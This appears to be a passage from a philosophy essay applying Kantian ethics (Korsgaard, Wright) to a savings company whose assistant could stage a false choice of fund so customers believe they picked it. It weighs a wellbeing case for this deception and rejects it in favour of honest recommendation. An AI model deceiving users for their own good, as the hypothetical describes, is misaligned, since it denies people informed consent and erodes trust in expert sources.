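Someone who cares most about how people's lives go may reject premise 4. Suppose that 60 of every 100 customers would still be saving after 20 years if the company assigned them the good fund, and 75 would be if they believed they had picked it. The staged menu would then give 15 more people about £80,000 each. They would be as pleased with their plan as people who had really chosen one, and no one would be worse off. Kant's objection can seem overly scrupulous here, because following it would leave 15 people poorer in old age so that all 100 could have an accurate belief about a menu.

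This argument depends on comparing the staged menu with no choice at all. The company could also offer the open recommendation and let people pick between real plans. If 72 customers then kept saving, the lie would add three savers instead of 15. Nobody has measured these numbers, but real choices motivate people too, and disclosing a default has usually reduced its effect only slightly, so an honest assistant could probably achieve much of what a dishonest one could.

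The company also has to keep the secret for 20 years, from its customers and from any employee who might tell them. If discovery would leave 20 fewer savers than the honest menu, the staged menu would do worse on average once the chance of discovery passed about 13 per cent, since 3 × 0.87 roughly equals 20 × 0.13. The damage might spread beyond the company's own customers. Wright (2019), in a doctoral thesis on Kant and lying, argues that consent must be informed as well as uncoerced, and that people can't be informed without expert sources they can rationally trust. Nadia can't check most of what an assistant tells her about funds. If she learned that one had lied to her, she would have good reason to doubt the next one, even if it was honest.

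The lie might still leave customers better off. Perhaps the honest assistant would keep only 62 customers saving, and perhaps the company is very good at keeping secrets. Someone who thinks that only wellbeing matters could then consistently defend the staged menu. But she would be defending a decision to deceive people for their own good, and would have to give up the claim that the company respected them. The argument's conclusion would still hold, although she wouldn't think it mattered much.

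Kantians needn't hold that deception is always wrong. Korsgaard thinks it is permissible to lie to a murderer who comes to the door asking for his victim, because he is himself a deceiver trying to make use of your honesty. She also takes from John Rawls the idea that ethics needs special principles for bad circumstances, including the care of people who are seriously ill or mentally disturbed. A bank that used a harmless pretext to stop a customer with dementia from emptying her account might be able to appeal to such principles.

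The savings company can't stage a choice and still respect Nadia, because she isn't deceiving anybody and can manage her own affairs. At worst, she may one day stop paying in. Korsgaard ranks respect above benevolence, but the company doesn't have to choose between them. It can tell Nadia which fund it thinks she should have and why, and that people often stop paying in after a few years. It can then ask whether she would like a reminder if she stops.
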